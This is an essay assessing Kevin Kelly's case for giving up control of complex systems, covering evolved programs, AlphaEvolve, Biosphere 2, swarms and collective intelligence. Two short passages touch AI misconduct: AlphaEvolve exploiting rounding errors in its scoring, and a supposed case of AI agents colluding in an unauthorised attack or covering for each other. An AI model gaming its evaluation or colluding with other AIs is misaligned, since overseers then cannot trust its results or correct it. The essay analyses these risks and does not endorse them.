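Hillis used evolution to design sorting networks, a task people had already done well. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of exchanges, each of which compares the numbers at two positions in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Five exchanges can sort any four numbers, by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. If the numbers start as 3, 1, 4, 2, the first exchange gives 1, 3, 4, 2 and the second gives 1, 3, 2, 4. The next two change nothing, and the last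 gives 1, 2, 3, 4.

The shortest possible network for sorting 16 numbers is hard to find. R. C. Bose and R. J. Nelson published a method in 1962 that needed 65 exchanges, and conjectured that nobody could do better. Others reduced the number to 63 in 1964, then to 62 and 60 in 1969. Checking a network is much easier than finding one. A network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list of numbers, so 65,536 (2¹⁶) tests are enough for 16 inputs.

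In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) bred populations of 65,536 sorting networks on the Connection Machine, a computer his company had built with the same number of processors. The program scored each network by the share of sample lists it sorted correctly, then bred the half that scored better with their neighbours on a grid. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 exchanges, the same number as the 1962 design.

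Hillis found two causes. The population settled on fairly good designs that any small change made worse. Also, after a few generations nearly every network passed most of the tests, so the scores no longer separated good networks from better ones.

Hillis therefore evolved the tests as a second population. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network at the same spot on the grid failed to sort. Lists that every network could sort died out, while lists that exposed a common flaw spread, so a flawed design could no longer take over. With parasites, the best network had 61 exchanges. Hillis says these runs were consistently better and faster, though he does not say how many he made.

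Kelly is right that this was "only a step short" of the shortest network that people had designed, but wrong that the sorters began as random sequences of instructions. Hillis gave them the 32 exchanges that open most of the best human designs and randomised the rest, so evolution needed to find just 28 more to match the record. It could hardly have beaten the record, because Hillis's encoding allowed no network with fewer than 60 exchanges. Evolution did improve on a record in 1995, when the computer scientist Hugues Juillé used an evolutionary search to find a network for 13 inputs with 45 exchanges, one fewer than the best known.

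### Can evolution in a computer keep going?

Ray wanted open-ended evolution, in which new kinds of organism keep appearing with no apparent limit. Kelly told him he doubted a computer had enough time to match nature. Ray shared the worry, but was struck by how fast his programs evolved and pointed out that their generations lasted a fraction of a second.

Ray's long runs did not settle the matter. Programs about 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then abruptly gave way to programs 400 to 800 instructions long. Long quiet periods then alternated with short chaotic ones. Two communities died out, probably because their programs had become too long to copy accurately at the mutation rate Ray had set. The longest run lasted 2.86 billion executed instructions, or about two days at the speed he reports for large computers.

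Later evidence suggests that time was not the main problem. In 1998 Mark Bedau, the philosopher who defined weak emergence, developed a way to measure how steadily a system accumulates successful innovations with Emile Snyder and Norman Packard. By this measure, the fossil record showed continuing growth, but two artificial-life models, one of them closely related to Tierra, did not. In his 1999 doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, Tim Taylor treated open-ended evolution as the central unsolved issue and introduced another relative of Tierra to study it.

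Researchers could get more complexity by rewarding simpler steps toward it. In Avida, a system much like Tierra, programs receive extra processor time for performing logical operations. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded simple operations as well as a difficult one, which checks, bit by bit, whether two numbers match. The difficult operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations, building on the simpler ones. When they rewarded only the difficult operation, it evolved in none of 50.

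Ray and the makers of Avida also wrote their first self-copying programs by hand. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tried to do without a handwritten one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in an extended version of a minimal programming language called Brainfuck. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as one program that could overwrite itself, then separated the halves and returned them to the soup without scoring them.

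At first, most programs did little, but in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, a program that copied itself onto its partner took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. One such program copied itself backwards, but the copy was identical because the program was a palindrome. The group got similar results with other languages, including the instruction set of the Zilog Z80, a 1970s processor, but not with SUBLEQ, a one-instruction language in which the shortest hand-written replicator is much longer. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) credits the computer scientist John Koza with earlier finding self-copying programs by random search.

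Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought that replicators arose mainly because the programs kept rewriting themselves and one another. Two years later, some of the same researchers tested this explanation and largely withdrew it. In the first experiments, they could detect a replicator only after it had taken over. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that recognises a replicator as soon as it appears. The test runs a program against random data for several generations and checks whether the copies still match.

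On average, the soup needed about 5 million tests to produce its first replicator. Drawing random programs took 29 million tests when every byte value was equally likely, but only 450,000 when the researchers made half of the bytes instructions. It took 94,000 when they also made the value 64 more common, which helps a program copy itself exactly one program-length away. Choosing these byte frequencies requires knowing something about what a replicator needs. When the researchers changed one byte in 200 at a time instead of drawing whole programs, only the last set of frequencies still produced a replicator in fewer tests than the soup.

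Interaction between programs mattered more for the spread of replicators than for their first appearance. When Knierim and colleagues stopped programs from building long copied passages out of earlier ones, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. In *Out of Control*, Kelly wondered what "magic" inside a web of simple parts lets it produce order. In this soup, chance can produce a replicator at least as well as interaction can, and interaction then spreads it. The experiments show that self-copying can begin without a designer if the programming language is suitable. Neither group has shown that evolution then continues without limit, and a 64-byte program has little room for anything beyond copying.

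### Training and AlphaEvolve

Kelly expected more from artificial evolution than from neural networks, which are webs of simple units joined by adjustable connections. He wrote that neural networks had achieved "only limited success" by 1994, and that the dream that a large enough field of them would produce reason had "vanished as soon as they tried it". This part of his forecast has held up poorly. The language models behind today's AI systems are very large neural networks, and their abilities have grown with their size.

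Such a network gets its billions of connection strengths through a process called gradient descent, rather than having them written by hand or evolved. During training, the network predicts the next word in a piece of text, and the computer measures the error. It then calculates, for all the connections at once, which way to adjust each one to reduce that error, and changes them all slightly. Evolution has no such calculation to guide it, since mutations are random and selection acts only on their results. With billions of connections to set, knowing the direction before each change means far less trial and error.

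The result still resembles what Kelly described, because it has abilities that engineers did not specify and cannot fully explain. But people choose the network's layout, the training text and the objective. After the first stage of training, they often add objectives, such as winning the approval of human raters or answering mathematical problems correctly.

Evolutionary search came back with language models producing the mutations. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. A person supplies a starting program and a procedure for scoring it. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes to the code. The system runs and scores each new version, then keeps a varied collection of good ones for the model to read next. Most random edits would break a program, but a model trained on a lot of code proposes much better ones.

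AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard comparison, Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied twice, takes 49. DeepMind said the system had also recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity through better scheduling and cut the training time of its underlying model by 1 per cent. In September 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI released an open successor, ShinkaEvolve, designed to need far fewer trials. It reached a record result for packing 26 circles into a square after about 150 trials.

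Both systems depend on how their results are scored. In 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It readily exploited loopholes in their scoring, such as rounding errors, so they had to write stricter checks. Hillis had automated part of the testing by letting the tests evolve, but he still decided what counted as a sorted list.

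Kelly was right that people would stop specifying their most complicated machines part by part. He was wrong about the main method, since training contributed far more than mutation and selection. Engineers also keep important control over the process because they still decide what it rewards. Tierra had no such target, and its programs became very good at exploiting one another but never did useful work for people.

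## Why did Kelly think it good to give up control?

Although Tierra's programs did no useful work, Kelly recommended that engineers build similar systems and give up some control over them. His reasons fit together as an argument, though *Out of Control* never formally presents them as one.

People want to build things that are too complicated to plan in full, such as minds, self-sustaining habitats and worldwide computer networks. These will meet conditions their builders did not foresee, so they have to adapt. In Kelly's view, only a swarm can adapt beyond a narrow range, and nobody can fully command or understand a swarm. Builders should therefore choose the parts and the rules, nudge the system when it strays, and otherwise let it run.

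The weakest part of Kelly's argument is his claim that only swarms can adapt. His reason is that a system with many parts can survive while some of them die or change to suit new conditions. That is a good reason to expect swarms to adapt well, but an army also adapts when its general orders a change of plan. Kelly's claim that only a collective can evolve is stronger, because biological evolution needs a population.

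### Benefits and faults

Kelly lists five benefits and five faults of swarms. Swarms can adapt and evolve, and they are resilient because many parts do the same job and a large failure at one level is only a small failure at the level above. He calls them boundless because each structure they build can support the next. Positive feedback, which produces only a screech in a public-address system, can produce more order in a swarm, as when one form of life makes a place habitable for others.

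The last benefit is novelty. In a swarm, a small cause can have a large effect, and the group can carry odd or imperfect members that may turn out to be useful. Linked parts can also combine in many ways. Twenty parts that can each be on or off have more than a million possible combinations, and thirty have more than a billion.

Kelly lists waste first among the faults of swarms. A swarm duplicates effort, much as a frog lays thousands of eggs to produce a couple of surviving young. No authority can give it orders. Nobody foresees how it will behave, which is fun in a video game but would be a national emergency in air traffic control. It is also hard to understand, because when A affects B and B affects A, no single part is the cause. Finally, it takes a long time to start, since each level has to settle before the next can work. Kelly expected the hardest lesson for people to be that "organic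 complexity will entail organic time".

Several of the faults and benefits come from the same features. Duplicate parts make a system both wasteful and hard to destroy, so an engineer who removes the waste also removes the protection. Kelly's example is the internet, which then linked 17 million computers. It suffered from worms and local outages and sent data by wasteful routes, but it did not fail as a whole.

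But Kelly overstates how hard swarms are to understand. He calls systems with loops of influence "unadulterated mysteries", yet biologists have since explained a good deal about how a bee swarm chooses a nest site, using one equation per site. Kelly is right that people can grow and improve tomatoes without knowing how a tomato cell works, but growers can do more for a crop if they understand its diseases.

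### Clockwork and shepherds

Kelly's advice to builders was more cautious than his book's title. He recommended clockwork for jobs that need complete control and a swarm for jobs that need complete adaptability. Most jobs need some of each, so he expected most machines to be hybrids. He also bet that people would deliberately make autonomous robots less adaptable, to stop them from going off on their own.

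Even where swarms are the better choice, Kelly still sees a role for builders in guiding them. He compares this to herding sheep. A shepherd cannot explain to the sheep where to go, but can use their fear of wolves by sending round a dog that wants to chase them. Similarly, a person who knows a system's tendencies can intervene at the few points where doing so has the most effect.

Elsewhere in *Out of Control* Kelly calls this sort of arrangement "co-control", giving the example of a jumbo jet. Landing one in bad weather requires managing hundreds of systems at once, faster than a tired pilot can, so engineers gave the plane an autopilot. The example illustrates shared control well, but it doesn't support the case for swarms, because engineers designed the autopilot to do a specified job and tested it against that specification.

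Kelly's rule is least helpful when a job requires both control and adaptability. An air traffic system has to cope with unexpected storms, delays and faults, but it also has to behave predictably for the people who depend on it. A sealed habitat with people inside needs both too.

### The nine laws

The last chapter of *Out of Control* turns the argument into nine principles for making "something from nothing", which Kelly says apply to systems as different as biological evolution and the city-building game *SimCity*:

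1. *Distribute being.* Spread the system over many small units, because anything it can do beyond the powers of its parts will come from their interactions.
2. *Control from the bottom up.* Let the parts respond to what is near them, because in a densely connected system fast-moving problems get round a central authority before it can act.
3. *Cultivate increasing returns.* Favour whatever helps to produce more of itself, as a language or a skill grows stronger each time people use it.
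4. *Grow by chunking.* Start with a simple system that works and add modules that can work alone, so that each new part has time to adjust to the others.
5. *Maximize the fringes.* Protect variety and remote corners, because a varied system can adapt through many small changes, while a uniform one needs an upheaval that may kill it.
6. *Honor your errors.* Allow mistakes, because every method stops paying once everyone uses it, and at first nobody can tell a better method from an error.
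7. *Pursue no optima; have multiple goals.* Be content with "good enough" at many things, because a system that puts everything into its best current method has nothing left for finding another.
8. *Seek persistent disequilibrium.* Keep the system between a balance in which nothing new happens and a turmoil in which nothing lasts.
9. *Change changes itself.* Let the parts alter the rules they follow, because in a large system each part gradually reorganises the others, and rules that suited the old arrangement may not suit the new one.

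Kelly does not claim that these are the only laws needed. They are also hard to apply, because they seldom specify amounts. Increasing returns reduce variety, as when nearly all of Deneubourg's ants settled on one branch of the bridge, yet under the law about fringes builders should protect variety. The eighth law is to balance order and turmoil, and Kelly admits that how to find that balance is still a mystery.

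None of the laws concerns what the "something" is for. Under the seventh, Kelly treats survival as the measure of success and says "if it works, it's beautiful". A builder usually wants a system to do more than survive.

### Building a small world

The most ambitious test of these ideas was Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse in Arizona where eight people lived from 26 September 1991 to 26 September 1993. Its designers hoped that a wide mix of species would settle into a stable ecosystem, and *Out of Control* describes how they put it together.

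The builders of Biosphere 2 wanted seven habitats: a rainforest on a concrete mountain, a savanna, a belt of thorn scrub, a marsh, an ocean with a coral reef, a desert, and a farm with living quarters. Workers mixed soil from basalt, sand and clay and added microbes. They made the ocean from bags of aquarium salt and a starter culture trucked in from the Pacific. For the marsh, Walter Adey of the Smithsonian Institution had about 30 cubes of mangrove swamp dug out along a 30-mile stretch of the Florida Everglades, from fresh water to salt, and reassembled them in the same order in a space 90 feet long.

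Half a dozen ecologists negotiated which larger species to include. Blueberries needed honeybees, but honeybees needed other flowers for the rest of the season, and those flowers would have taken up too much room. Termites would have broken down dead wood, but they also ate the sealant around the windows. Nobody knew how many moths a bat eats. The ecologists dealt with their ignorance by building spare links into the food web, so that a lizard whose main prey died out would have something else to eat.

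They also put in more species than they expected to survive. Adey predicted that 30 to 40 per cent would disappear in the first two years, after which the team could restock with its second guesses and lose fewer. He told Kelly that an ecosystem holds far more information than anyone's head, so people who attempt only what they can control and understand will fail. The team made giving up control one of its principles of ecological design.

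In practice the Biosphere 2 crew kept a good deal of control. *Out of Control* calls them "copilots". They spent several hours a day weeding the wild areas, cutting back plants that spread too far, and pruning others so that new growth would absorb carbon dioxide. The basement below them was full of machinery. John Allen, who conceived the project, and Mark Nelson, one of the eight crew members, list 120 pumps and 50 air handlers in *Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one (1991–1993)* (1999). They say that specialists set the temperature, humidity and rainfall for each habitat. The mission therefore tested a swarm guided by people, which is the arrangement Kelly recommends.

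### Where the oxygen went

Oxygen makes up 20.9 per cent of ordinary air. In Biosphere 2 it fell to about 18 per cent in the first five months and then more slowly, reaching 14.2 per cent in January 1993, a loss of nearly a third. The crew had headaches, slept badly and could hardly climb stairs. The managers then broke the seal and brought in liquid oxygen by tanker. When crew members first stepped into the enriched air, some ran about and turned somersaults. The oxygen rose to about 19.5 per cent and was 18.3 per cent when the mission ended eight months later.

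The oxygen loss began in the soil. The designers wanted large harvests, so they had mixed in a lot of peat and bog mud, to a depth of nearly a metre on the farm. Microbes fed on this organic matter, taking in oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants do the reverse in sunlight, but the building's frame blocked more than half the light, and both years were unusually cloudy. By one estimate, plants could take up only about half of the soil's carbon dioxide in winter.

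But microbes could not be the whole explanation. They give off roughly one molecule of carbon dioxide for every molecule of oxygen they use, so a loss of nearly 7 percentage points of oxygen should have left several percentage points of carbon dioxide in the air. The highest daily level was about 0.4 per cent.

Jeff Severinghaus, a graduate student at Columbia University, found most of the missing gas in the concrete. New concrete contains calcium hydroxide, which reacts with carbon dioxide to form calcium carbonate, the main mineral in limestone. In the cores he compared, the carbonate layer was about 2 centimetres thick inside the building and 0.2 centimetres thick outside. Across all the bare concrete, this was enough to account for the missing gas. Microbes had turned the oxygen into carbon dioxide, which the concrete absorbed, so plants could not release the oxygen again.

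The same concrete protected the crew from a worse danger. According to a later estimate, carbon dioxide would otherwise have built up to over 2 per cent of the air in a single winter, several times the highest level the crew recorded. Biosphere 2 kept its carbon dioxide within limits partly because of a building material that nobody had chosen for that purpose.

Kelly's account of the oxygen in *Out of Control* is milder than this. He reports a fall to 15 per cent, calls the drop bewildering but "not catastrophic", and compares the air to that of Lhasa in Tibet, which is about right. He also mentions concrete as a possible cause, before anyone had published the answer. But he doesn't mention the tankers, which had arrived well over a year before his book came out, so a reader could easily conclude that the crew put up with thin air until the end.

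Kelly thought Biosphere 2 might still need time to "pop". Keepers of saltwater aquariums use the word for the moment, often after about six weeks, when a new tank's bacteria suddenly get its ammonia under control. Kelly says this could take years or decades in Biosphere 2, or never happen. The oxygen figures give his idea a little support. The level fell by about 0.6 percentage points a month in the first five months, 0.35 in the next eleven, and 0.15 in the last eight, although the last stretch missed most of the dark season. Microbes would eventually have used up the richest organic matter, but the crew needed enough oxygen to breathe in the meantime.

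The people who ran the mission judge it more favourably than most outsiders do. Allen and Nelson say that the eight crew members came out healthy, that they had not polluted Biosphere 2, and that its plant growth had increased by about half. They report that the farm supplied 81 per cent of the crew's food and that a later crew grew all of its own for six months. In *Some Ecological and Human Lessons of Biosphere 2* (2018), Nelson calls the project the greatest experiment in ecological self-organisation ever undertaken. His examples include the coral reef, which survived, and the desert, which turned into scrubland. However, the reef needed chemicals to keep its water from becoming too acidic and people to remove the algae.

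The oxygen shortage counts against Kelly's first premise. According to the same geochemical estimates, half as much organic matter in the soil would have prevented it. The designers could not have predicted which insects would thrive, but they could have worked out how much organic matter to use, and before closure they had listed falling oxygen among the dangers to watch. Some parts of a very complicated system are simple enough to plan, including, in this case, the oxygen supply that the crew's lives depended on.

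### A savanna near Chicago

The other restored ecosystem Kelly describes did better in the end. In the early 1980s, Steve Packard tried to restore prairie in clearings outside Chicago. *Out of Control* reports that he sowed wildflowers and lit fires to clear the brush, with the motto "Let the fires decide". The thickets did not burn, so he and his helpers cut them down with axes. By the third year, the prairie plants were doing badly in the shade and the brush was coming back.

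Packard did not recognise the grasses that did well. He looked them up and found that they belonged to a savanna, a grassland with scattered trees, which had almost vanished from the region after farmers stopped the fires. He searched old cemeteries, railway edges and horse paths for other savanna plants. Their seed was pulpy and sticky, unlike the dry, fluffy seed of prairie plants, a sign that animals spread it, not the wind. Rare flowers filled the fields within two years of sowing. A drought in 1988 killed many foreign weeds, bluebirds nested the following year, and a butterfly typical of savannas later appeared without anyone bringing it.

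Packard gave up some control. He let the plants, fires and insects interact without directing them, and species arrived that he had not planted. He also revised his idea of what belonged there when his attempts failed. But he still wanted a native ecosystem, and he kept cutting the brush and adding species until he had one. If he had left the outcome to the fires alone, the land would have become a thicket.

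The ecologists Stuart Pimm and Jim Drake studied the same problem in flasks at the University of Tennessee. They added between 15 and 40 strains of algae and tiny animals one at a time, in different orders. According to *Out of Control*, each mixture settled into a lasting community, usually within 10 to 15 days, though Pimm had half expected the mixtures to drift for ever. Some communities were green, some brown and some white, and nobody could predict which colour a flask would turn. In computer models, 10 to 20 species could have dozens or even hundreds of stable arrangements, and changing the order of arrival could lead to a different one.

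Kelly concludes that a stable ecosystem is easy to reach "if you didn't care what system you arrived at". But people usually do care, and the flasks show that although a system left to organise itself will probably reach some kind of order, the chance that it reaches the order they want may be one in dozens.

### What selection favours

The main objection to giving up control is that selection favours whatever persists and spreads, which may not be what people want. To justify letting systems run, Kelly therefore needs a reason to expect that selection will produce what people want.

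Kelly had seen in Biosphere 2 that the species people wanted were not always the ones that survived. All the bumblebees, hummingbirds and finches that the crew had brought in died, while three English sparrows that had got in before closure thrived. *Out of Control* reports that Stewart Brand teased Linda Leigh, the crew's biologist, about her attachment to the finches and told her to "go with success" and keep the sparrows. The biologist Lynn Margulis had predicted that the whole place would "go to Urban Weed", meaning the sparrows, dandelions and cockroaches that do well wherever people have broken up the land. Kelly doubted that eight people could prevent this for long in a world of 3,800 species. According to The Scientist's *Biodiversity Impacts Humanity*, most of the vertebrate species and all the pollinating insects died within a year, while ants and cockroaches multiplied.

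Brand's advice makes sense for someone who wants only a living system, but it is poor advice for anyone who wants fruit, which needs pollinators, or who cares about finches.

Selection does sometimes favor what people want. *Are We Losing Control?* repeats an old argument about boats. A badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two and nobody copies it, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Sailors are happy with the result because they also want boats that stay afloat. The paper also suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did. Selection matches people's wishes less closely in this case, because the features that spread are those that keep people using the site, and people can keep using something they wish they used less.

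Like the sailors, a swarm's scouts share a fate, because they all depend on the colony's survival. Farmers get useful animals by choosing which ones breed. The shared fate in one case and the farmer's choice in the other tie what survives to what the participants want. Having many parts and no leader does not provide that tie.

Kelly can reply that a swarm only has to give people more of what they want than a plan would, even if it doesn't always succeed, and nobody had a workable plan for a rainforest under glass. This supports giving up control over the details, but not over which results to keep. In the cases that went well, people kept that control. Packard chose the savanna, Hillis chose correct sorting, and the Biosphere crew weeded.

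### Winner and Joy

The American political theorist Langdon Winner wrote about technology out of control 17 years before Kelly, and regarded it as a political failure. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the technical means they already have. A school that buys machines to mark tests, for example, may begin to teach only what the machines can mark. He also argues that large technical systems work like laws, because they determine how people live, although nobody has voted on them. As the systems grow more complicated, the people who depend on them understand them less and lose the power to change them.

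In Winner's view, Victor Frankenstein's real fault was that he made a creature and then abandoned it. Winner proposes that people occasionally dismantle or disconnect parts of their technology to find out what they depend on and whether they want to depend on it. From this standpoint, saying "nobody is in charge" can be a way to avoid blame, because somebody always picks the parts and the rules. In Biosphere 2, for example, a few designers picked the soil, which affected the air that eight people had to breathe.

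Kelly comes closest to an answer when he writes that "whether we understand a system or not, we are responsible for it". He and Winner therefore agree that makers should not abandon what they make. But Kelly says little about who should guide a system, or what other people can do when they dislike where it is going.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised a different worry in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (machinery built on the scale of molecules) and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single self-copying robot or engineered germ can become many before anyone stops it. Joy proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to pursue some kinds of knowledge, which would mean giving up the machines themselves rather than,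 as Kelly wanted, control over them.

Kelly gave his fullest answer to such proposals in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He argues that bans only delay a technology, because someone elsewhere will build it, and that nobody can learn its real effects by thinking about it beforehand. He recommends trying new technologies early, watching them constantly, correcting harm quickly and moving bad technologies to better uses. This is sensible when the harm is slow and reversible, but it does not answer Joy's worry, because correction takes time and something that copies itself can spread in the meantime. Biosphere 2 provides a minor example. A curve-billed thrasher, a bird that nobody had meant to include, got in and ate the bees and butterflies. The crew tried every trap they could think of and never caught it.

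Brown and Duguid (2001) also opposed Joy, arguing in *Don't Count Society Out* that he had left out society. They accept that self-replication is a serious problem but say that prophets of technology have tunnel vision, expecting inventions to lead directly to their consequences and missing how society and technology change each other along the way. If Brown and Duguid are right, the future is less fixed than Joy feared. But laws, protests and refusals to buy are forms of control, and they work only if people use them.

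### Many AIs in place of one

The British science writer Matt Ridley has applied Kelly's kind of optimism to AI. He told a London conference in 2026 that people who fear a single all-powerful machine are using the wrong pronoun: "It's not it. It's them." The Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley* reports that he expects "a whole ecosystem of different species of AI", each with its own niche and each held back by the rest. He said that viruses and great white sharks would kill people if they could, but none of them takes over because other living things compete with it. On this view, having more AIs will make people safer.

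The analogy supports less than Ridley wants. Rivals can stop one predator from taking over without protecting its prey. Some species also do take over, such as the weeds and ants in Biosphere 2 and, on a larger scale, humans, whom no competitor has held in check for a long time. The same report says that rivalry would drive the AIs to keep improving, so the rivals each one had to restrain would also grow more capable.

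Ridley's argument also depends on the AIs competing, but they might cooperate. If hundreds of AI agents joined in an unauthorised attack, their numbers would add to the danger. A large population restrains its members only if they have conflicting aims and some of them gain by stopping the others. Such conditions sometimes occur in nature, as when worker bees eat one another's eggs, but natural selection took a very long time to produce them. Developers would have to create them among AIs on purpose, for example by rewarding one system for reporting another's misconduct, and then check that the systems had not learned to cover for each other.

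## Do connected people or machines form a mind?

Kelly thought that people could form a swarm too, and his example in *Out of Control* is a crowd playing Pong, an early video game based on table tennis. In 1991 nearly 5,000 people at a computer graphics conference in Las Vegas sat in a dark hall, each with a cardboard wand that was red on one side and green on the other. A camera located every wand, and a computer counted the colours. People on the left controlled one paddle, and people on the right controlled the other. Red moved a paddle up and green moved it down. The two halves played a reasonably good game almost at once, and they adjusted within seconds when the ball went faster.

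Kelly credits the system to Loren Carpenter, a graphics programmer, while *Techniques for interactive audience participation* (Maynes-Aminzade, Pausch and Seitz) credits both Loren and Rachel Carpenter.

### What the averaging did

Each paddle moved with the share of red wands on its side of the hall. One wand among about 2,500 changed that share by only 0.04 percentage points, so a single mistake hardly mattered. People who flipped their wands too early offset those who flipped too late. Everyone on a side could see the ball and wanted to hit it. The paddle responded at once, so people who saw it overshoot could flip their wands back.

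Carpenter had already chosen the game, divided the hall, given each person two options and written the rule that turned thousands of choices into the movement of two paddles. When he asked the audience to form a green "5", he drew the circle it should fill and projected a map on which people could find their own wands. Kelly points out that a bird has no such view of its flock. By the usual definition, the audience was not quite a hive mind, because its members understood what the group was doing.

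Carpenter then gave the audience a flight simulator, with the left half controlling roll and the right half controlling pitch. The plane took time to respond, so the crowd overcorrected. The plane lurched, and the audience abandoned two landings. Afterwards they rolled it through a full circle and gave themselves a standing ovation. Kelly writes that they pulled up "without lateral communication", although he has just described factions shouting for red and green.

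In *Embrace the Swarm*, part of a book he published in 1998, Kelly tells a more impressive version of the story, in which the 5,000 novices landed the jet. He adds that about five years after the first show, Carpenter asked an audience at the same conference to steer a submarine and collect sea monster eggs. The submarine did not move, because people's commands cancelled out. Then Carpenter called out, "Why don't you guys go to the right?", and the submarine set off at once, with the audience handling the details.

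Kelly concludes that a swarm sometimes needs a little leadership. A more specific explanation is that averaging works well when people disagree about an amount, such as how far to raise a paddle, but badly when they have to choose between alternatives. If half the people steering a car want to pass a tree on the left and half on the right, averaging their choices steers the car into the tree. Honeybees avoid this problem because recruitment and stop signals lead the swarm to settle on one nest site. Carpenter's program had no similar mechanism, so he made the choice himself.

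### The global mind

Kelly expected computer networks to do worldwide something like what the wands had done in one hall. In *Out of Control*, he forecasts a "global mind" with no centre that unites computers, telephones and human brains. He says people will not know what this mind is thinking, because "the design of a mind does not allow the parts to understand the whole". Elon University keeps the passage in a database of early predictions about the internet.

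Kelly (1994) made the case to a wider public in *The Electronic Hive*, published in Harper's Magazine in May 1994 opposite an essay by the literary critic Sven Birkerts. He describes an internet whose users exchange hundreds of millions of messages a day with nobody in charge. He compares it to a beehive and argues that a brain is also a network of lesser minds with no "I" in command. He says George Orwell was wrong about computers, which were "not the beginning of authority but its end".

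The comparison with the brain supports part of the forecast, because if a brain has no commander, a mind does not need one. But many things without a commander, such as city traffic, are not minds. The comparison also doesn't show that people will be as ignorant of the network as neurons are of the brain, since people, unlike neurons, can measure the network they belong to and argue about it. And if nobody can perceive the global mind's thoughts, it is hard to see what observation could count against the forecast.

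The internet also had more of a centre than Kelly allowed. Computers find one another by name through a directory, and a few organisations controlled the master copy. In January 1998 Jon Postel, the engineer who had long looked after the directory, emailed the operators of eight of its main servers and asked them to take their copy from his computer instead of the official one, and they did.

More connections do not necessarily make a network cleverer either. *Out of Control* itself mentions a paradox, described by the German mathematician Dietrich Braess in 1968, in which a new road can make every driver's trip longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers can take either of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes a minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, and each trip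 takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Now someone builds a very fast link between the midpoints of the routes, so that a driver can use both narrow roads. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, so every driver prefers it to a wide one. All 4,000 use both narrow roads, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

### Kelly's superorganism

Kelly later tried to treat the global mind as a biologist would a new species. In *Technium Unbound*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Kelly (2014) calls it a planetary superorganism made of people and all their connected technology.

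Kelly gives four marks of a superorganism: it regulates something, stays slightly off balance, has emergent behaviour, and follows scaling laws, meaning that some of its properties change with size in a regular way. It can pass through four stages, starting as a very large manufactured machine, then becoming autonomous, like a starfish or a mushroom, then intelligent, perhaps like a mouse, and finally conscious. He placed the world's technology in 2014 just above the first stage and called it a planet-sized mushroom.

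As part of his evidence, Kelly counted a quintillion transistors, 55 trillion links and 100 billion clicks a day. He said the links and clicks were about as numerous as the connections in one human brain, and the machine was doubling every 18 months. But a brain's abilities depend on which neurons connect to which and on how those connections change with experience, and links between web pages don't produce abilities in either way.

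He also says that animals use up to about ten watts per kilogram and that data centres come close to this. A two-kilogram laptop that draws 20 watts also uses ten watts per kilogram, so the figure does not distinguish organisms from machines. His comparison with cities is better founded, since the physicist Geoffrey West and colleagues found that wealth and crime both grow faster than a city's population. Kelly admits that nobody knows whether the same holds for technology as a whole.

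The bigger difficulty is that the planetary network has never had to compete with others, because there is only one. Honeybee colonies became well organised because badly organised ones died out. The network's companies, programs and websites do compete, but what helps one of them can harm the whole. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle made a similar objection in 1981 to Gaia, the hypothesis that living things regulate conditions on Earth for their own benefit.

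Kelly's fourth stage raises a question that philosophers have taken seriously. In a 2015 paper, Eric Schwitzgebel argued that if consciousness depends only on how matter is organised, the United States is probably conscious, because its people exchange a great deal of information and respond together to threats. He offered this partly as a puzzle for materialists. One reply, from integrated information theory, is that when systems that could be conscious overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious, so the citizens are conscious and the country is not. If "mind" means only an ability to solve problems, researchers can test for it without first settling the question of consciousness.

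### When groups beat their members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 voters, this rises to 99.9 per cent. But if each voter is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right only 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

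The theorem also assumes that people judge independently. If all 101 people copy the same newspaper, they are right as often as the newspaper. Even a weak tendency to err together makes the majority much less reliable. When the correlation between any two voters is 0.1, the average of their votes varies as much as that of about nine independent voters, and a majority of nine independent voters would be right 62 per cent of the time. At that correlation, even a million voters are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

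When a group estimates a quantity, the squared error of its average guess equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. If the right answer is 100 and three people guess 90, 100 and 140, their average is 110, so its squared error is 100. That is the members' average squared error, about 567, minus the variance, about 467. The squared error of the group's average is therefore never larger than the members' average squared error, and for a given level of individual error, it shrinks as the members disagree more.

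In a 2011 study, Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing other people's answers affects a group's estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border and the number of murders in Switzerland in a year. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Some saw none of the others' answers, some saw the average and some saw every answer. Those who saw other answers gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but the group's estimate did not become more accurate.

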